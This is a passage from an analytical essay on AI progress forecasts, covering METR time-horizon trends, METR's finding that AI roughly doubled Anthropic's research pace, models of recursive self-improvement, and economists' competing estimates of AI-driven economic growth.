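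Cotra made the opposite mistake. Her January forecast was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, already half of what she had forecast for December. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that were longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In early March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

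She had good reason to revise her estimate, but she raised it more than fourfold in seven weeks, largely because of one model whose horizon METR could measure only roughly. The autumn figure of 40 hours is well below her revised estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 may come closer to it, since its lead over GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index would correspond to a horizon of about 80 hours.

Extrapolating the recent trend was more accurate than any of these forecasts. The doubling times METR published in January 2026 implied a time horizon of 29 hours by early October based on models since 2023, or 63 hours based on models since 2024. The actual figure was between the two.

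### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, assumes growth faster than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 16 months instead of 20, and twenty take about 35 months instead of 80. After 40 months, the formula gives an infinite horizon.

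After one year, the horizon in this example is only 1.3 times as long as with a constant four-month doubling time, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better than the other two. The doubling time has since fallen, but a single switch to a faster exponential explains the fall just as well as the scenario's steady acceleration does.

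So far the scenario's curve has been too high. It predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, so in August of that year a commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. The best models ended the year at about half an hour, an eighth of the prediction. By autumn 2026 the curve had risen to roughly 17 to 22 hours, judging from Naam's ratios. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, as estimated, it is about a third to a half of what the curve predicted, and the relative gap has narrowed, at least on METR's tasks. Mowshowitz judges that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up AI research.

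There is also a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra points out that a team can divide up a month-long project but can't usefully divide up an hour of debugging. Most very long projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length, with some agents managing others.

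She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports a colleague's suggestion to measure a task's difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. If he is right, the horizon measured in one person's hours could soon start to grow faster than exponentially. Part of that growth would come from the unit of measurement, since going from one month to two would require less new ability than going from one hour to two.

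### How far to trust the line

Extending the recent trend gives a useful forecast for about a year ahead. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The two ends of that range give time horizons that differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year, 4.9 after two and 24 after four. The starting level was also uncertain, by a factor of about four for Opus 4.5. Better measurements of today's models would therefore do the most to improve forecasts up to about two years ahead, while the doubling time matters more for longer forecasts.

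These figures assume that the pace stays the same. Lindy's law gives a rough estimate of how long it will last. If the current pace began in early 2024, it is nearly three years old, so it has about a 75% chance of lasting one more year and an even chance of lasting three more. A forecaster should run the calculation with both the long-run and the recent doubling time, and treat a large difference between the two results as a warning.

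Dates are easier to forecast than levels when growth is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold error in the horizon is an error of only one year in the date. It also helps to forecast a quantity that somebody will measure. A forecast of 167 hours on METR's tasks should not be read as a claim about general AI capability, which *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues has no good scale.

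One model's surprising result is a reason to adjust a forecast, but usually not to replace it, especially when the model is near the limit of what the test can measure. For dates more than about three years away, the inputs to AI progress are a better guide than the past trend in capabilities. A forecast for 2030 depends mainly on whether investors will pay for several more years of rapid growth in computing capacity, and on how much AI research will be automated by then.

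## Does progress speed up when AI does AI research?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. This is good evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than most forecasters thought, but much weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

AI companies improve their models by using more computation and by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation. Finding these algorithms takes research labour, and AI now supplies part of it. Better models do more research, which yields better algorithms and, in turn, better models.

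Each turn of this loop gives researchers more help but uses up some of the easier-to-find ideas. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take, depending on how much research effort grows with each one.

| Growth in research effort per doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
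|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 14.2 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |

In the top row, AI helps, but progress still slows down. In the bottom row, the intervals never add up to more than 18 months, however many doublings follow, as in hyperbolic growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the general condition. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capability of the models. An elasticity ε is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. With human labour and computation held fixed, progress accelerates if

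ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The term before the plus sign is the effect of past discoveries on new ones when AI does no research. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. The product after the plus sign represents the loop. It multiplies the effect of capability on research by the effect of algorithms on capability. Growth is exponential if the sum of the two terms is exactly 1, and it slows if the sum is lower. The sums for the table's rows are about 0.6, 1 and 1.6. Roodman's equation for world output has the same threshold, because his B is this sum minus 1.

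Even a fully automated laboratory slows down if new ideas get harder to find more quickly than its researchers improve. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it unquestionably would.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and add that the gain per point has been rising lately. Their paper appeared in September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic.

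### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most earlier evidence about AI's help with research came from people's impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran with early-2025 AI tools, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the tools, yet believed the tools made them faster. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about its models for a risk report in February 2026, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about their technology.

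The assessment of 5 November 2026 used much better data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

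The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

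Bot Mutiny reports a speed-up of only 1.4 across models from all developers, about the same as on Epoch AI's public index. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, Anthropic's scores have risen relative to its competitors', and a company can gain on others partly by adopting what they have found.

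METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR they see "signs of life". Anthropic gives a similar description. It says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, as reported in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people were still leading most of the research.

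The public cannot check the 80% because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its reason was that the information could help other AI developers. The redacted evidence might strengthen the case, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between capabilities and safety.

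Anthropic had reached a similar number itself. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

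### Other lines through the same points

METR's line for the recent models rises by about 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) drew other lines through the same scores. One jumps when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and more capable family of models, then rises 1.63 times as fast as before. It fits the scores quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

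A jump with no change of pace afterwards would be much less important, since one unusually good model could cause it. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone is not enough, but says the whole pattern may be noise because the margins of error are very large. The difference between 1.6 and 1.9 is well within those margins.

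METR's time horizons suggest a smaller change. If a point on Anthropic's scale equals one on Epoch AI's, 29 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every two months. METR's latest doubling time for leading models is 3.6 months, which corresponds to about 17 points a year. The two scales may differ, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be ahead of everything METR has tested, but a doubled pace should show up in public time horizons during 2027.

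The cause of faster progress is harder to establish than the speed. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them considers it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which came from a training method that people developed. On a graph of capabilities, the effect of a new method can look the same as that of AI increasingly speeding up AI research. METR saw the staff numbers and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is better evidence than an outsider could get from the graph.

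### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of training computation and the gain from better algorithms, so the percentage growth rates of the two approximately add. If total progress doubles while computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If they supplied a share s of earlier progress, they must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is more than twice their old rate. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 follows if s was between two thirds and a half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

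Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and computation for experiments E are equally important, and combines them with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(L × E)

With E unchanged, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour.

Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months at that pace, AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as productive. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day. A team of ten working for one day would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided.

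The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies her reasoning to METR's full range. It assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up and leaves out the allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

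Giving labour an equal weight of 0.5 in the formula is also only a convenient assumption. A 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would need less than four times as much labour if the weight were 0.7, and 21 times as much if it were 0.3.

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about twelvefold. This is weak confirmation, given METR's experience with such reports. Thomas Kwa used a more objective measure in METR's *Notes* in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, which under standard economic assumptions implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. That is a lower bound, and the models have improved since. Cotra's argument shows that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling labour, but the figure of ten could easily be wrong by a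 factor of three.

### A forecast that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% together imply. The *AI 2027* scenario reached that speed-up five months later.

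Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

The forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table shows the dates from their different methods.

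| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

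Several of the methods share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They rely on Anthropic's measurements, its staff's reports or METR's estimate, and an error in any of these would change more than one date.

The February date deserves the least weight. Lifland and his co-authors got it by keeping only the few runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of 1.7. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and the estimate is accurate. But METR's range is wide, so a forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should suspect that the true figure is lower. And if 1.7 is right, the model may have the wrong structure, which would make even the matching runs unreliable. Lifland and his co-authors looked for a mistake in the model and reached no strong conclusion. When they also require the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the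 predicted date moves later.

The direction of these forecasts is easier to defend than their dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. As recently as February, a simple model by Kwa projected that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032.

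### Nearer automation, uncertain explosion

Faster progress towards automation leaves open what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the two by dividing the loop into three stages and asking what METR's findings imply about each.

A moderate rise in capability index scores has brought a large increase in how much AI contributes to research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed. This is also the main reason he expects full automation sooner, since AI has less far to go and is improving faster.

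He changes his mind less about how much extra labour adds to total research effort. More labour helps only if researchers can test the additional ideas. They have already doubled the pace without running out of computing power for experiments, though they may still run short later.

He thinks research effort now yields slightly more capability than before, because some of the recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made improvement easier. A sceptic who attributes less of the acceleration to AI's labour must attribute more of it to these better returns.

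Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he thought but could still go either way, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. The 15% threshold supports his caution. If Cotra's tenfold uplift came entirely in the past year, while Anthropic's index rose by 29 points, each point added 8%, which is close to the earlier estimate of 9% and far below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would require the whole uplift to have come within about 16 points, or seven months at Anthropic's current pace. This is possible, since Lifland and colleagues infer that each point has recently been adding more than the last, but the published figures do not show that it happened.

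Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. METR estimates that progress is already about twice as fast, with people still leading most of the work. If both estimates are relative to the pace before AI helped, either most of the speedup has already happened or one of the estimates is wrong.

### Computation for experiments

Economists often describe a bottleneck with the CES formula that Hanson used for his growth modes. With labour L and experiment computation E weighted equally, it gives

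research output = (½L^a + ½E^a)^(1/a)

When a is close to zero, this is Cotra's square root. The further a falls below zero, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour increases, with E held at 1.

| Labour uplift | a near 0 | a = −0.5 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
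| 1,000 times | 32 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4 | 2 |

If algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast as before because of extra labour, the last column is wrong, since it implies that no amount of labour could produce that speed-up. This is why Davidson says METR's finding rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. The finding is still consistent with the middle column, where a 14-fold uplift gives the 2.5-fold speed-up but no number of AI researchers could raise the speed-up above 4-fold. Overall progress would then level off at 2.5 to 3 times its old pace. In its first year, such a research effort would look much like one without a ceiling.

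Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR saw Anthropic's internal analysis of the question, which gives its finding some weight, but that analysis has been redacted.

Davidson also raises the possibility that many algorithmic improvements depend on scale. Some methods may work only in training runs larger than any so far, so researchers can't find them by running more small experiments. This hardly matters while companies keep enlarging their training runs, but it would be a serious obstacle to an explosion that is supposed to take place within months on existing chips, because new methods would run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far accompanied growth in computation, so there is no historical evidence of what happens when that growth stops. They also warn that AI may become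 very good at improving its scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at other economically valuable work.

### What to measure in 2027

Anthropic's index is the obvious way to test this. A steady rise of 29 points a year would mean that AI has sped up progress without causing it to keep accelerating. A return towards 15 would suggest that the boost was temporary, or that new ideas are becoming harder to find faster than AI can compensate. If AI's improvements to AI research are compounding, the rate should pass 40 well before the end of the year. The index needs harder benchmarks for this test to work, since METR reports that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on the current ones.

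Other companies' results would help identify the cause of the acceleration. OpenAI has models close to Anthropic's and also uses them for research, so its progress should speed up by a similar amount if AI is causing most of the acceleration, but not if Anthropic has mainly been hiring well and catching up.

Companies do not publish the most useful numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided between people, data, running AI researchers and computation for experiments. The spending figures could reveal a bottleneck early. Under Cotra's assumption, the share spent on experiments stays constant as AI makes labour cheaper. If that share keeps rising, computation is becoming the scarce input, and the columns with a ceiling are closer to the truth.

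In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates its computation. It also plans to give outside evaluators continuing access. None of the proposed figures directly measures labour uplift, the increase in researchers' output from using AI. A company could measure it by giving randomly chosen research teams last year's models for a few weeks and comparing what they achieve with the work of teams using current models. METR ran a similar experiment with software developers in 2025.

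## Could AI speed up the growth of the whole economy?

If AI could do nearly all the work people do, including physical work and research, standard growth models predict that output would grow many times faster than today. Economists who expect little change mostly doubt that AI will soon do that much. The statistics for 2026 show no clear acceleration so far.

### Why growth has been steady

Economists often describe output with a formula in which technology multiplies the combined contribution of machines and workers:

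Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.7

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They add up to 1, so doubling capital and labour doubles output, just as adding a second identical factory with its own workforce doubles production without needing new designs. If technology improves too, output more than doubles. Davidson bases his case for explosive growth on these increasing returns.

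Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to more of nearly every input. Extra output has always paid for extra machines, but in the richest countries it stopped leading to extra people around 1880. Since then, growth in income per person has had to come from technology, which depends on research. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, uses estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. These imply that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 25%, so research effort must grow about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year.

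Davidson puts about 75% probability on the view that a growing population, and the growing number of researchers it brings, explains the steady economic growth of modern times. On that view, economic growth will slow this century as population growth slows, unless something replaces the missing researchers.

### What AI labour would change

People can use output to buy AI workers, just as they use it to buy machines. The table shows what happens when an economy doubles more and more of its inputs. It assumes that people always invest the same share of output, that machines don't wear out, and that the stock of machines was growing 3% a year before the doubling.

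| What doubles | Output rises | Machines then grow by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.23 times | 1.8% a year |
| Machines and workers | 2 times | 3% a year |
| Machines, workers and research effort | 2.5 times | 3.7% a year |

Adding machines alone brings diminishing returns, because somebody has to run them. If people could also buy AI workers and AI researchers, the bottom row of the table would apply. Each doubling of the inputs would then raise their growth rate by a quarter, which produces hyperbolic growth.

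This acceleration starts slowly. The growth rate of inputs would take more than ninety years to rise from 3% a year to 30%, but only about ten if it started at 15%. In this simple model, explosive growth before 2100 therefore requires an early jump in the growth rate, which would have to come from building AI workers quickly.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how quickly that could happen in a model with no technological progress at all. Their condition for explosive growth can be rearranged as

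growth rate = 30% × s × ($150,000/c)^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost of enough computing power to do one worker's job. They put c at about $15,000, based on chip prices in 2023 and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With a saving rate of 20%, growth is then 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6%.

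The formula also ignores wear and tear, which matters for chips. If machines and AI workers lost 30% of their value every year, people would have to save about 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, to keep growth at 30%. Cheaper chips would help, since a tenfold fall in c makes growth five times faster. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each.

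A more basic objection is that AI workers would not add consumers. Output can double along with the human population without anyone getting richer, but if the AI workforce doubles, the same number of people have to find uses for the additional goods. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, but reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

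*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares many such models. In almost all of them, growth accelerates dramatically once machines can replace labour in making goods, including more machines. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. AI companies are automating software research long before anyone has automated construction or mining, so the faster progress inside those companies is weak evidence about the whole economy.

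### Davidson's one in ten

Davidson's 2021 report put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimated a more than 30% chance that AI able to replace workers this widely would arrive in time, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did.

Davidson's estimate for the arrival of such AI now looks low, and the larger uncertainty is now whether growth would follow. A forecaster who puts the chance of arrival at 80% and keeps Davidson's one-third chance that growth follows gets a 27% probability of both.

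Davidson thinks a bottleneck probably wouldn't prevent growth of 30% a year, because there would be huge incentives to remove it and only one country would need to succeed. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, but it was copying technology that existed elsewhere. People already run companies that grow by 30% a year, but those companies can hire from the rest of the economy. Neither example shows that a whole economy could keep up such growth at the frontier of technology.

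In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every economist put at least a 90% probability on average growth in income per person staying below 5% a year until 2100. The survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expect by default, but not of what they would expect if machines could do all jobs.

### Nine objections

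Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow even if AI could do most or all work. The table shows how likely they think each reason is to be enough to prevent it.

| Objection | Probability | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10% to 33% | Restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10% to 33% | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold |
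| Automation takes many decades | 10% to 33% | The last tasks AI takes over add the most output |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10% to 33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10% to 33% | Past estimates show little consistent bias |
| Ideas become too hard to find | 1% to 10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
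| Customers prefer human workers | 1% to 10% | This applies to perhaps 5% to 10% of tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | 1% to 10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets a limit | 1% to 10% | The limits are still far away |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. The table alone doesn't support even odds. If the nine objections were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, there would be only a 24% chance that none of them applied. They argue that the objections are correlated, because AI good enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others. That makes it more likely that all nine fail. This is plausible, but their estimate depends heavily on it.

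On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers defeated the bans, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed them. They also compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control. A sceptic could point instead to nuclear power, a useful technology that many countries have restricted for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would be worth far more than nuclear power and would also bring military advantages.

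Slow automation is one of the more convincing objections because it doesn't depend on anything being impossible. Suppose full automation would eventually raise output 10,000-fold. If that rise were spread evenly over 80 years, output would grow 12% a year. For growth to average 30% a year, the whole rise would have to happen within about 35 years. But the rise would be uneven. If each task makes the others more valuable, growth is modest while AI takes over the early tasks and extremely fast near the end.

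A shortage of natural resources could lower the growth rate without stopping growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of land to their model and find that

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the share of income earned by everything that people can build. Today r is about 33%, the share of capital. If machines replaced workers and land earned 5%, r would be 95%. With technology improving 1.3% a year, growth would rise from about 2% to 26%. Land would then prevent hyperbolic growth, but an economy growing at 26% would still double about every three years.

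### If a fifth of the work cannot be automated

Suppose AI can do 80% of all work in unlimited amounts at almost no cost. Only people can do the remaining 20%, they can't do it any faster, and every product needs it. If everyone stays in their present job, output cannot rise, because the human work limits how much can be produced. If everyone whose work AI now does moves into the remaining work, five times as many people do it and output can rise fivefold. In general, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/f, where f is the share of work that AI cannot do.

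This limits how far output can rise, but growth could still be fast until output reaches that limit. A fivefold rise means growth of 3.3% a year if it takes 50 years, or about 30% a year if it takes six. The six-year case is unlikely because workers need time to retrain, and a redundant programmer cannot become a surgeon in a few months.

Customers and companies can usually replace scarce human work to some extent, for example by buying more goods and fewer services. The CES formula from the previous section, applied to tasks, allows for this through its parameter a. When people move into the remaining work, output rises by a factor of

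f^((1 − a)/a)

and when they stay where they are, it rises by f^(1/a). The table gives both results for f = 20%.

| How easily other work can replace the human part | People stay put | People move |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 time (no rise) | 5 times |
| With difficulty (a = −2) | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| Moderately (a = −1) | 5 times | 25 times |
| Fairly easily (a = −0.4) | 56 times | 280 times |

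Erdil and Besiroglu consider a = −2 pessimistic, because studies of the US economy estimate that a is between −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measure how easily capital replaces labour in general, and replacing one essential task with another may be harder. The bottom row also assumes unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most about tenfold, even with full automation.

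Nobody knows what share of work AI cannot do, but it is probably well above 20% today. AI models that can only do computer work leave all physical work to people. If physical work were half of all work and nothing could replace it, output could at most double.

### Why Jones and Acemoglu expect less

Economists also call such bottlenecks weak links. The usual example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones of Stanford (2026) argues that growth can accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.)

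Jones's strongest evidence is the history of computing. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2%. The economist Timothy Taylor suggests in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that a forecaster told in 1970 about this increase in computing power might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

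By the same reasoning, an unlimited supply of software would make the US only about 2% richer if substitution is moderate, because software makes up about 2% of US output. This follows from the formula in the table with a = −1 and people staying put, where output is multiplied by 1/f. Making 2% of the economy unlimited leaves f at 98% and raises output by about 2%. Making 80% unlimited leaves f at 20% and raises output fivefold. Jones's example is therefore compatible with very large gains from AI that can do most kinds of work, and Jones himself calls an acceleration distinctly possible.

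Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to estimate the timing in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster in tasks done by machines than in tasks done by people. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past growth to it.

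Their projections are mostly modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two of them. One is that output will be 4% higher by 2040, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The other is that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

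That disagreement is mostly about AI. Jones and Tonetti take their numbers from US data since the 1950s, when each new machine could do a narrow range of jobs and people had to find the next use for it. The data are a good guide if AI spreads through the economy as computers did, but they are little help in predicting the effects of AI that can learn a new job by itself.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached an even lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) with a short calculation:

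productivity gain = share of tasks that AI takes on × average saving on them

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

The method is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the two estimates, which came from studies of early language models and the tasks they could help with. If AI took on half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25%, or about 2.3% a year for ten years. An agent that can complete a week of programming on its own makes Acemoglu's 4.6% look too low, but nobody has yet measured the right figure.

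### Forecasts from 0.1 points to 100%

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published predictions of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Most economists in the collection expect 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and most people who work in AI expect 3 to 30. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs predict 1.5 points, the top of the economists' usual range, while Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek predict 2.8.

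OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites some of the boldest predictions from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", thinks 30% or more is possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, apparently every year.

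The table shows what each forecast would mean if its growth rate lasted ten years. Where a forecast gives only the growth AI would add, the table adds it to 2% growth.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1.2 times |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 3.5% | 1.4 times |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 4.8% | 1.6 times |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | 2.6 to 4 times |
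| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 times |
| Douglas | 100% | 1,024 times |

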